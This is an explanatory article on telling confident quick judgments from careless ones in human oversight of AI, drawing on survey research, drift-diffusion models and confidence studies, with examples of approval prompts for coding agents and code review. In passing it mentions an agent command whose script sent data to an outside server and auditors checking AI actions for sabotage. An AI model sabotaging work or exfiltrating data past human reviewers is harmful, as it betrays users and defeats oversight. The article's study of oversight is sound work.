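# Telling Confident Quick Judgments from Careless Ones in Human Oversight of AI

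## Why is a fast oversight judgment hard to interpret?

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor AI systems, with the power to correct or stop them. Much of it consists of small decisions, many of them made in seconds. For example, a software developer might be working with a coding agent, an AI system that plans a task, runs commands on the developer's computer and reads the results. The agent asks for permission to run `npm run analyze`, which starts a script in the developer's project. Two seconds later, the developer clicks "approve".

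A developer who approves a command in two seconds may have written the underlying script last week and know exactly what it does, or may have approved forty prompts since lunch and clicked only because another one appeared. The system records the same two-second approval in both cases. The difference matters because the command's name doesn't show whether it is safe. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which the script behind this same command sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the script contained.

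### Where quick judgments enter

The developer's click is an oversight judgment, meaning a person's decision to accept, reject, rank or label something an AI system produced or proposes to do. Its response time runs from when the item appears to when the system records the decision. Conviction is a firm judgment that the person formed by taking in the item, however quickly, and it may still be wrong. Inattention is answering without taking in enough of the item for the answer to depend on it. Survey researchers call much the same thing careless responding, which *More than just noise* defines as failing to read or adequately process an item's content.

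The most important word in the definition of inattention is "depend". If the developer would have approved a command that wipes the whole disk in the same two seconds, then the approval carried no information about the actual command, even if that command happened to be harmless.

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for an arrangement that relies on such judgments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data while a system operates. Quick judgments enter in at least four places:

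- A rater compares two answers from a model and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and developers train models on large numbers of them. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the reasons why raters may put systematic error into this training signal.
- A user answers an approval prompt, as in the case above.
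- A moderator works through a queue of items that a filter or another user has flagged, and clears or removes each one.
- An auditor checks an AI system's past or pending actions for signs of sabotage or error. UK AISI warns that such an auditor may face a stream of data in which nearly everything is fine.

The difficulty remains under scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI when its work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In one proposal, two AI models argue against each other and a person decides which is right. In another, the person judges with help from an AI assistant. UK AISI explains that the idea is to reduce hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment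 is reliable. A person still has to answer the easier question, so the reduction achieves little if that person isn't paying attention.

### The steps a careless reviewer skips

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) divides answering a survey question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes to mind into a judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the available answers.

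The four steps apply fairly directly to the developer. Understanding means working out what the command would do. Retrieval means recalling what the script contains and what the agent has changed in the last few minutes, or looking it up in the log. The developer then judges whether the command is acceptable in this project and reports the judgment with a click. An ordinary approval record includes only the click.

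People often satisfice, which means they give an answer that is good enough to move on, with less effort than a good answer needs. Jon Krosnick took the term from the economist Herbert Simon and described two forms of it in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps of answering but does each one less thoroughly, and settles for the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment, reads the question superficially, and looks in its wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to pick and defend. If there is no cue, the choice may be arbitrary. Krosnick and Presser treat full effort and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, with most careless answers somewhere between.

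A strong satisficer can find plenty of cues for approving `npm run analyze`. The command looks like something developers run every day, and "approve" is the answer that lets work continue. Rettig and Blom, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, point out that web survey respondents can go further and pick an answer without reading the question at all, which rules out the other steps too.

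Krosnick and Presser name three influences on satisficing: the difficulty of the task, the respondent's ability and the respondent's motivation. They describe ability as partly practice at thinking about a topic and partly having already formed judgments on it. This makes response time hard to interpret, because an expert can retrieve a ready-made judgment almost at once, while a careless reviewer also finishes early without retrieving one. The drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it triggers a decision, explains precisely how their times can coincide.

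### Speed and attention come apart

If speed and attention were the same thing, two of the four cells below would be empty.

| | Attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A radiologist sees a mammogram for half a second and senses that something is abnormal | A developer approves the fortieth prompt in a row without reading it |
| Slow | A programmer rereads the requirements, writes an extra test and finds a bug | A reviewer opens a code change, answers email for twenty minutes, then approves it |

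*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that expert radiologists can use an overall impression from 500 milliseconds of viewing to help separate normal mammograms from abnormal ones. When the radiologists could look for as long as they liked, the signal in their first impressions did not change dramatically. This shows that a first impression from a very short look can contain real perception, but not that half a second is enough for a full diagnosis.

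Long delays can also mislead, by making reviews seem more careful than they were. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The median wait from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. As the same reviewers gained experience, the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Most of the added time was probably spent waiting in a queue, since it was measured from when the agent submitted the code, not from when the reviewer opened it. The longer wait is therefore not evidence of closer scrutiny. The fall in comments does not prove carelessness either, because the agents' code may have improved.

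Rettig and Blom's experiment measured how common each combination of speed and attention was among survey respondents. They showed 4,026 members of a German online panel a text containing a hidden instruction to click the logo instead of answering the question below. Anyone who clicked the logo must have read the instruction. The researchers also classified respondents as too fast if they took less than 300 milliseconds per word. About 51% of respondents took long enough and passed the check, and about 32% were too fast and failed it. Another 10.2% were too fast but had read the instruction, and 6.9% took long enough but failed. Speed and attention agreed for roughly five people in six, so response time is some evidence of attention. It is much weaker evidence about any one person, because about one in four of those classified as too fast had read the text.

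### Reviewers who look and still miss the problem

Attention does not guarantee a correct judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not expose. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

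In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the mandatory check, such as running an example or questioning the agent, but they often checked the wrong thing. One task involved a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. A participant could spend several minutes rerunning the example in good faith and come away firmly but mistakenly believing that the code worked.

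In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for timing them.

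Other reviewers read the item attentively but cannot evaluate it. They may hold no firm view, and telling them to slow down will not help. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation", accepted the code and ran the test cases. In five tasks, participants produced output that revealed the defect but did not recognize what it meant. Untrained viewers of mammograms performed at chance both after half a second and with no time limit.

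A fast answer can also be a sensible response to a question the rater can't answer. UK AISI notes that very easy and very hard choices are both best made quickly, since extra time adds little to either. A rater who cannot tell which of two proofs is sound may realize this within seconds and pick one. The label is then close to random, even though the rater paid attention and used the time well.

Time was somewhat informative in the programming study. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the bug after finding it. Visible activity was no better guide, since participants went without typing for 62% of the time when they caught the defect and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

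### Why a high score proves little

Ignoring time and measuring only how often a reviewer is right works badly on an ordinary stream of work. If 98 of every 100 actions an agent proposes are harmless, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the harmful actions.

A conscientious reviewer can easily score lower. Let $b$ be the share of bad actions, $c$ the catch rate (the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects) and $f$ the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Then

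$$\text{accuracy} = (1-b)(1-f) + bc.$$

With $b = 0.02$, someone who catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones scores 94.7%. To match the reviewer who approves everything, they would have to wrongly block no more than about 1.6% of harmless actions. That is a demanding standard. In Wauters's game, about 34% of commands were threats, and wary players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Even there, 7% of players approved every prompt, though doing so would be right only about 66% of the time.

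A high approval rate also doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts were probably for safe commands. Attentive users and users who never read the prompts would both approve nearly all of them.

The catch rate separates confident quick judgments from careless ones, but ordinary work provides hardly any data on it. About two in a hundred actions are bad, so a reviewer's measured catch rate after a hundred decisions will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%. Measuring it also requires knowing which actions were bad. These problems explain the interest in planted checks, which are items with a known right answer that a supervisor mixes unannounced into the real work.

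### The cost of guessing wrong

A supervisor who has only response times to go on may mistakenly discard judgments that reviewers made with conviction, which wastes expert time. In Rettig and Blom's data, 43.8% of the respondents wrongly classified as inattentive from their response times had a high level of education, compared with 33.2% of the whole sample. The researchers attribute this to faster reading. An oversight program that threw out fast answers could likewise lose the work of its most fluent reviewers.

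Discounting quick answers would also teach reviewers to stall. Once reviewers learn that quick answers do not count, both careful and careless ones can decide and then wait ten seconds before clicking. The supervisor then gets slower reviews and loses whatever information the response times held.

The opposite error is to trust answers given without real judgment. If the answer approves a command, the harm may be immediate and impossible to undo. Careless preference labels harm the model through training, and their errors may not average out as random noise would. Strong satisficers look for the answer that is easiest to defend, so their mistakes can be biased in the same direction. If hurried raters all favor the answer that looks more polished, hiring more of them will not correct the error. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of degraded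 oversight.

Trusting a careless judgment and questioning a sound one rarely do equal harm. Approving a command that deletes a company's database is far worse than asking an expert to look twice. But for a single preference label among many thousands, the expert's time may well be worth more than the label.

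## How can a convinced and a careless reviewer take the same time?

A reviewer may answer quickly because the evidence is strong or because they decide on very little evidence. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to separate these two causes. For simple choices between two answers, it predicts which answer a person gives and how long they take.

### How the model works

Suppose a rater has to pick the better of two AI answers. In the model, the rater takes in small pieces of evidence one after another and keeps a running total, which goes up with evidence for the better answer and down with evidence for the worse one. The evidence is noisy, so some of it favors the worse answer. Once the total has moved far enough in either direction, the rater chooses. Four quantities determine what happens:

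- Drift, written $r$, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the better answer. It reflects the quality of the evidence the rater is getting. Drift is high when one answer is plainly better, and close to zero when the two are nearly tied or the rater isn't reading.
- The boundary, written $a$, is how far the total must move before the rater chooses: up to $a$ for the better answer or down to $-a$ for the worse one. A high boundary makes choices slower but more accurate, because the noise has time to average out.
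- The starting point is the total before any evidence comes in. It is zero for an unbiased rater.
- Non-decision time is the rest of the response time, which the rater spends on things like taking in the display and clicking.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, give two short formulas for someone with no starting bias. With the noise scaled to a standard size,

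$$P(\text{better choice}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

The function $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small and levels off at 1 when $x$ is large. So with strong evidence, a decision takes about $a/r$, the distance to the boundary divided by the speed. With no useful evidence, it takes $a^2$, the average time for noise alone to move the total to either boundary.

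For a convinced reviewer with $a = 1$ and $r = 2$, the formulas give a 98% chance of the better choice and a mean decision time of 0.48 units. A careless reviewer with $a = 0.695$ and $r = 0.1$ has the same mean decision time but makes the better choice only 53% of the time. The times match because the convinced reviewer's total moves quickly to a distant boundary, while the careless reviewer's total wanders until noise carries it to a nearby one.

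Mean time cannot distinguish these two reviewers, and the spread of their times hardly helps, since the standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.39. Many other combinations of drift and boundary would also give a mean time of 0.48.

Sorting one reviewer's answers by speed doesn't solve the problem either. *Fast and slow errors* explains that in the simplest version of the model, an answer's speed is unrelated to whether it is right if all items are equally difficult. Real data rarely fit this exactly. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, show how varying difficulty makes errors slow. In their illustration, a person takes 400 milliseconds on easier items and gets 5% wrong, but takes 600 milliseconds on harder ones and gets 20% wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, wrong answers average 560 milliseconds and right answers about 490. In a mixed queue, a careful reviewer's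 slow answers may therefore be less reliable than the fast ones.

### Does the reviewer slow down on hard items?

A supervisor can learn more by comparing a reviewer's times on easy and hard items. If the convinced reviewer moves to an item so unclear that drift falls from 2 to 0.1, mean decision time rises from 0.48 to about 1.0. Someone who isn't taking in the items has a drift near zero on all of them, so they answer easy and hard ones at the same pace.

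The table adds a hasty reviewer, who looks at each item but demands little evidence.

| Reviewer | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Careful ($a=1$) | 0.48 units, 98% right | 1.00 units, 55% right |
| Hasty but attentive ($a=0.695$) | 0.31 units, 94% right | 0.48 units, 53% right |
| Inattentive ($a=0.695$, drift always 0.1) | 0.48 units, 53% right | 0.48 units, 53% right |

On easy items, the hasty reviewer is faster and far more accurate than the inattentive one, so a supervisor who distrusted the fastest reviewer would suspect the wrong person.

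In principle, a supervisor could also use the size of the slowdown to estimate a reviewer's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. The ratio of the time on a nearly impossible item to the time on an easy one is about $ar/\tanh(ar)$, where $r$ is the drift on the easy item. Accuracy on the easy item depends on the same product, $ar$. A reviewer who takes 2.07 times as long on the hard item should therefore be right about 98% of the time on the easy one, and one who takes 1.57 times as long should be right about 94% of the time. In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) studied six people who judged the direction of moving dots. They fitted a related model to the response times alone and used it to predict how often each person was right, with good results.

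Ratcliff and McKoon measured the slowdown in 15 students who judged whether dots were moving left or right. As the motion became harder to see, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% and mean response time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. That is a much smaller proportional rise than in the table, partly because response time includes non-decision time. Most of the change came from the slowest answers. The cutoff for the fastest tenth of answers rose by less than 40 milliseconds, while the slow end of the range rose by as much as 300. A supervisor looking for a slowdown should therefore check a reviewer's slower answers as well as the average.

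The hard items don't have to be nearly impossible. Palmer and colleagues calculate that when accuracy has dropped to 75%, mean response time has already risen 91% of the way from its fastest to its slowest value.

A reviewer who doesn't slow down on hard items may still be paying attention. An item that most people find hard may be easy for an expert. A careful reviewer may also see that an item is a toss-up and settle for less evidence. If they lower their boundary from 1 to 0.695 on the hard item, they finish in 0.48 units, the same time as on the easy one. Their times then match the inattentive reviewer's on both kinds of item. Only their accuracy on the easy items still distinguishes them, and measuring that requires items with known answers.

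Slowing down on hard items can also be a misleading sign of care if those items are longer. A reviewer who scrolls to the bottom of every item before clicking will spend more time on long ones, even without understanding them. The comparison works best with items of similar length that differ in how clear the right answer is.

### A head start for "approve"

So far the total has started at zero, but a reviewer who expects most actions to be harmless may start closer to "approve". Ratcliff and McKoon describe how experimenters produce this bias by making one answer correct more often or by rewarding it more. The bias can be reasonable, because most proposed actions are harmless.

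Let $z$ be the head start, so that the total begins at a distance $a-z$ from "approve" and $a+z$ from "reject". If an action is harmful and the evidence pulls toward "reject" with drift $r$, the chance that the reviewer approves it anyway is

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{2r(a+z)}-1}{e^{4ar}-1}.$$

With $a=1$, $r=2$ and no head start, the reviewer wrongly approves 1.8% of harmful actions. This rises to 13.5% if they start halfway to "approve" ($z=0.5$), and to 67% if they start nine tenths of the way there. This reviewer still extracts evidence just as well, but noise often carries the total over the short remaining distance before the evidence can take effect.

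The head start also changes the speed of right and wrong answers. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, derive formulas for the decision times of correct and mistaken choices separately. For this case, the mean time of an approval is

$$T_{\text{approve}} = \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{2a}{\tanh(2ar)} - \frac{a+z}{\tanh((a+z)r)}\right],$$

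and replacing $z$ with $-z$ gives the mean time of a rejection. With the reviewer starting halfway to "approve", approvals take 0.25 units on average and rejections take 0.67. On harmful actions, the reviewer's mistakes are therefore fast and their correct answers slow. On harmless actions it is the other way around: correct approvals are fast and the rare mistaken rejections are slow.

When the evidence is equally strong, wrong approvals take exactly as long as right ones, so a supervisor can't find the wrong ones by looking for the fastest. Quick approvals and slow rejections don't show carelessness either, since an attentive reviewer who starts out leaning toward approval would produce the same pattern.

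### Guessing some of the time

In the drift-diffusion model, a person under time pressure lowers the boundary, which makes all of their answers somewhat less reliable. In the older fast-guess model, which the psychologist Ollman proposed in 1966, each answer is either a guess, made as soon as the item appears, or a fully considered response. Under time pressure, people guess more often, but their considered responses stay just as slow and just as good.

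Suppose a guess takes 0.25 seconds and is right half the time, while a considered response takes 0.65 seconds and is always right. Someone who guesses on half the items will average 0.45 seconds and be right 75% of the time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes two predictions of this model. Average accuracy should rise linearly with average time as the share of guesses falls. Wrong answers should also be faster on average than right ones, because all errors come from guesses. In the example, wrong answers average 0.25 seconds and right ones 0.52.

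Oversight would be easier if the fast-guess model were true, because a supervisor could discard the cluster of very fast answers and trust the rest. If reviewers have instead lowered their boundaries, there is no such cluster to discard.

Early evidence suggested that people answered faster by guessing. In *Correction for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time* (1971), the psychologist Yellott reported three experiments in which accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect, yet the estimated time of a considered response stayed almost constant. Heitz suggests that the task, telling colors apart, may have been so easy that people could meet the tight deadlines only by guessing.

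Swensson (1972), in *The elusive tradeoff*, used a harder task, in which people judged which way a nearly square rectangle was tilted. In the first experiment, Swensson paid seven volunteers for correct answers and charged them about $1.38 for every second they took. All seven discovered that guessing could pay. Some pressed the same key over and over, some alternated keys, and some gave the answer that had fit the previous item. Their response times fell into two clusters, with few between 240 and 280 milliseconds. But in two further experiments, people were still more accurate when they took longer, even after Swensson excluded the fast guesses, so guessing, though common, could not explain the whole effect of haste.

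Heitz reports that researchers largely stopped treating guessing as a complete explanation, partly because wrong answers are sometimes slower than right ones. Combining the two models works better. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects* (Ratcliff and Kang, 2021) reanalyzed an experiment in which 20 people judged the orientation of a striped pattern under five levels of time pressure. Answers faster than 300 milliseconds were no better than chance. For all but one participant, the fastest answers came 31 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, too soon to be a reaction to it. The combined model estimated that people guessed on about 74% of trials under the greatest pressure, 20% under the next level and none under the other three. The model fitted the data well when the guessing rate varied with time pressure but not with how hard the pattern was to see.

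A supervisor can also check for a mixture without fitting the whole model. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* describes what happens when people switch between two strategies and only the proportions change. At one response time, both strategies are equally likely to produce an answer, so changing the proportions makes no difference there. If a supervisor plotted a reviewer's response times under light, medium and heavy workloads, all three curves should cross at that point. In the paper's example, strategies averaging 500 and 600 milliseconds give curves that cross at about 590. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, examine how well a statistical test based on this property works in practice. Such a test could show that a reviewer mixes two ways of answering,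 but it wouldn't identify which answers were guesses.

### Confidence and decision time

Kiani and colleagues' experiment with moving dots also measured confidence. Participants answered by looking at one of two bars, and where they looked on the bar showed how sure they were. When the motion was equally strong, they were more confident in their faster answers, even among answers that were wrong.

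Speed and confidence might both simply reflect how clear a particular display was. To test whether time itself affects confidence, the researchers inserted 160 milliseconds of reversed motion into half of the trials with the weakest motion, to cancel some of the evidence already gathered. On those trials, the five participants took 223 milliseconds longer on average and were less confident, with no detectable change in accuracy. The researchers conclude that people use the time a decision takes as a clue to its difficulty.

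The basic drift-diffusion model can't fully explain these results. In that model, the total is always at the same boundary when a person decides, so confidence can depend only on decision time. But in the experiment, stronger motion made people more confident even when their response times were the same. Kiani and colleagues therefore use two totals that race each other, one for each answer. A person can be more confident when the losing total is far behind.

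Later work has found the same general pattern. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, people's more confident judgments of motion were faster and more accurate. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* extends the link to preferences. People choosing among three options decided faster and more confidently when they valued the best option well above the next one.

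Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't give a supervisor evidence that is fully independent of their speed, because part of their answer may come from noticing how quickly they decided. The participants in these experiments were trying to do the task, so the results don't show how sure an inattentive person feels. A careless reviewer who takes their own speed as a sign that the item was easy could become overconfident, but none of these experiments tested that.

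### Decisions that take longer than a second or two

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage choices with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, say it may work somewhat beyond one second, but they think people who take much longer are probably making several attempts to decide. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their finding about confidence extends to longer, more complex decisions.

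The model may be a fair approximation for someone deciding whether a familiar one-line command looks normal. But someone reviewing a code change might read the description, open two files, search for other uses of the same function and then run a test, and what they find at each stage determines where they look next. The standard model can't represent this because it treats evidence as arriving at a constant rate. It is still plausible that attentive reviewers spend longer on harder code, but the formulas can't predict how much longer.

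Reading time can also hide the difference between easy and hard decisions if it varies a lot from item to item. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which uses these formulas to learn people's preferences, treats non-decision time, which includes reading, as constant for each person. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

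Variation in reading time makes a careful reviewer's slowdown on hard items much harder to detect. For a rough calculation, suppose the careful reviewer in the table takes 0.48 seconds to decide on easy items and 1.0 second on hard ones, and non-decision time, including reading, is constant. About two dozen items of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown at the 5% significance level. If reading time instead varies with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the same test requires about 550 items of each kind.

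## When does a quick answer reflect a firm view?

Social psychologists have long used response time to measure how strongly people hold their attitudes. Russell Fazio and colleagues described an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. The stronger the link, the faster the evaluation comes to mind. In a typical experiment, they showed people a single word, such as "cockroach", and timed how quickly each person pressed a key to evaluate it. Fazio called this ease of retrieval the attitude's accessibility. A developer who already trusts a script has a similarly accessible answer when an agent asks to run it.

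### Do people stand by their quick answers?

In 1991, John Bassili and Joseph Fletcher brought response timing into telephone surveys. Interviewers asked respondents for an opinion and then gave them a counterargument. People who changed their minds had taken longer to give their first answer than people who kept to it.

In *Response Latency Versus Certainty as Indexes of the Strength of Voting Intentions*, Bassili (1993) had interviewers time respondents as they said how they would vote and ask how final that intention was. Response time was a better predictor than stated certainty of who went on to vote differently from what they had said. In The Vindicator's *Response time to opinion survey predicts what voter likely will do*, Bassili gives the rule of thumb that each extra second cuts 8 percent from the chance that someone turns out and votes as stated.

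Later results are more mixed. *Two-timing* (2000) reports that response times improved predictions of people's votes up to a year before a federal election, but recommends analyzing minority and majority populations separately. Meyer and Schoen (2014) found that accessible intentions predicted behavior better only in some respects, and that the result depended partly on how they measured response time.

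### Fast for whom, and for how long a question?

Some people answer everything quickly. Mayerl, Sellke and Urban (*Analyzing cognitive processes in CATI-Surveys with response latencies*, 2005) studied this baseline speed in a telephone survey of 2,002 people in Germany. Respondents who were slow on three easy factual questions, such as their age, also tended to be slow on the attitude questions (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation rose to 0.47 when the researchers measured baseline speed with harder questions, which asked respondents about their own character.

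The simplest correction subtracts a person's baseline from their response time. In this survey it overcorrected: habitually slow people now tended to look fast. Mayerl and colleagues instead used a regression across all respondents to predict each person's time from their baseline, and kept the difference:

$$\text{corrected time} = \text{observed time} - (\alpha + \beta \times \text{baseline}).$$

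For example, suppose the regression gives $\alpha = 1$ second and $\beta = 0.5$. The expected time is then 2 seconds for a reviewer with a baseline of 2 seconds, and 4 seconds for one with a baseline of 6 seconds. If both take 3 seconds, the first was slower than expected and the second was faster.

The choice of baseline questions matters too. Fazio advised using questions unrelated to the topic and avoiding those at the start of a survey, when people are still learning the format. Even with a good baseline, correcting response times had mixed results for Mayerl and colleagues. They expected attitudes to healthy eating to predict people's dietary intentions better when people answered quickly. After they removed the times that interviewers had marked as invalid, the clearest support came from times corrected with the harder baseline questions. But under a looser rule for removing times,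 uncorrected times also showed the effect on an overall measure of intentions.

Long questions take longer to read, so researchers also try to exclude reading time. In telephone surveys, the interviewer can start the clock after reading the question aloud. Web surveys usually include reading time. Mayerl (2013), in *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys*, cites work by Mulligan and colleagues (2003) in which both kinds of timing led to the same substantive results. That is reassuring for short survey questions, but an AI system's output can run from one line to several pages, so a supervisor could add the item's word count to the regression as a second predictor.

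Baseline correction can hide a reviewer who is careless all the time. If someone clicks after one second on every item, one second becomes their baseline, and no single click stands out. Baseline speed also depends on more than ability. In Mayerl and colleagues' survey, instructions to answer quickly cut the baseline on hard questions by about 0.2 seconds. A supervisor therefore needs the raw times as well as the corrected ones.

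### Quick agreement

Mayerl (2013) used the same telephone survey to show that quick answers can come from a habit of agreeing. Interviewers asked some people whether they agreed with "I like abstract thinking" and others whether they agreed with "I do not like abstract thinking". Among those who answered faster than the median, 60% said they liked abstract thinking when they could say so by agreeing, but only 31% did when they had to disagree. If all the quick answers had reflected firm views, the wording should have made little difference. Slower respondents showed the opposite pattern, with 30% saying they liked it by agreeing and 47% by disagreeing. Two similar questions produced the same results, but less strongly.

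Quick answers also seemed to reflect real conviction in Mayerl's analysis of 1,114 respondents, which used people's general attitude to charities to predict their attitude to donating. A one-point difference in general attitude predicted a difference of 0.80 points in attitude to donating among fast respondents and 0.53 among slow ones. But fast respondents were also the only group in which a tendency to agree with everything had a detectable effect. Slow respondents drew on more of their specific beliefs about what donating would achieve.

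Mayerl expected experience to separate the two kinds of quick answer, and used charity membership as a sign of experience. The habit of agreeing had a statistically significant effect only among fast nonmembers. But the estimate for fast members (0.053) was almost as large as the estimate for fast nonmembers (0.064), so membership did little to show whose quick answers were sound.

"Approve" is the agreeable answer to an approval prompt, so reviewers may give it out of habit. A quick rejection goes against that habit, so it is somewhat better evidence than a quick approval that the reviewer looked at the request.

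### Fast, confident and wrong

The psychologist Asher Koriat questioned whether confidence tracks the truth at all. In an early experiment, people matched words from unfamiliar languages, such as Yoruba, with their English meanings. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and were right more often when they felt surer. This link between confidence and accuracy was puzzling because they didn't know the languages.

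Koriat proposed that participants were sensing which answers most people would find appealing, and that these answers were correct more often than not. To test this, Koriat ran a second experiment with many word pairs on which most people choose the wrong meaning. On those pairs, participants felt surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) extended the result to general knowledge. People were more confident in the answer that most people chose, even when it was wrong. They also reached that answer faster and chose it more consistently when they saw the same question again. Koriat (2011) found that confidence followed popularity in perceptual judgments too. Across 16 experiments in several domains, *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) again found that people were more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones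 on items that fewer than half of people answered correctly.

Koriat explains this with the self-consistency model. A person facing a choice samples a few considerations from memory, each favoring one answer. They go with the majority, and their confidence depends on how well the considerations agree. Because people share much of their knowledge, they sample from similar pools. *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011) simulates a version in which a person draws up to seven considerations but stops early if three in a row agree.

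Suppose 70% of the considerations in the shared pool favor one answer. Under these rules, about 86% of people will choose that answer, after an average of 4.7 draws. Those who choose the other answer will need an average of 5.5. The popular answer is faster because a run of three comes sooner when most considerations point the same way. The calculation is the same whichever answer is right, so if the shared considerations are misleading, about 86% of people will be wrong, and they will be quicker and more confident than the 14% who are right.

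Koriat and Adiv tested the model on 41 psychology students, who said whether they favored or opposed each of 50 controversial topics, such as the death penalty. The clock started when a student clicked to show that they had finished reading. In the first round, students took 2.86 seconds on average to give the majority answer and 3.85 seconds to give the minority one. Their confidence averaged 78 out of 100 for majority answers and 62 for minority answers. The gap appeared among both liberal and conservative students.

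Each student answered the whole list seven times over two days. On issues where students changed their answers, they gave their more common answer in 2.29 seconds and their less common one in 3.49 seconds. The speed of a first-round answer also predicted whether the student would repeat it. That result was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out issues on which the student never changed sides.

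Bassili instead thought that minority answers were slow because people hesitate to express unpopular views. Social pressure seems less likely to explain why the same student would be slower on days when they gave an answer that was unusual for them but not for others. It could still contribute to the difference between majority and minority answers.

Koriat's findings mean that a firm, quick judgment in oversight can be wrong in a predictable way. When a command looks familiar, such as `npm run analyze`, most of what comes to a developer's mind favors approval, so mistakes will mostly be approvals of harmful actions that look routine. Asking five developers instead of one may not help, because they will all think of the same considerations. If four approve quickly and one hesitates before rejecting, the rejection deserves a closer look.

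### When does taking longer help?

Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, compared response times with accuracy on longer tasks. They used data from 1,020 adults in Germany who took a computer-based test at home with no overall time limit. Some tasks required reading, such as finding the latest time children may arrive at a preschool. Others required problem solving, such as searching several simulated websites for ones that met a list of conditions.

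People who took longer were less likely to be right in reading tasks but more likely to be right in problem solving. For a typical task, each extra unit of log time changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −0.61 in reading and +0.56 in problem solving. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of being correct. With natural logarithms, doubling the time cuts the odds of a correct reading answer by about a third and raises the odds of solving a problem by almost half.

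Skill and difficulty could reverse either effect, as four of the researchers' examples show:

| | Skilled person, easy task | Less skilled person, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +1.69 |

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work a person can do automatically. A good reader finds a fact in a short text with little effort, so a long delay suggests something has gone wrong. A hard problem requires people to work through several steps, and those who stop early miss some.

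An expert's fast answer is credible on a routine item and more doubtful on one that needs working out. A security engineer may recognize a safe command at a glance, but needs longer to tell whether a change to five files leaves a gap in a login system. Deciding which items are routine is difficult, and reviewers or supervisors who judge by appearance will misclassify the misleading ones.

Where people spend their time also matters. In one task, 182 people looked for job sites that required neither a fee nor registration. Total time had no detectable relation to success, but people who spent longer on the two sites that met the conditions were more likely to succeed, and those who spent longer on the search results page were less likely to. For a code reviewer, time spent in the changed file is probably better evidence of care than total time with the review open.

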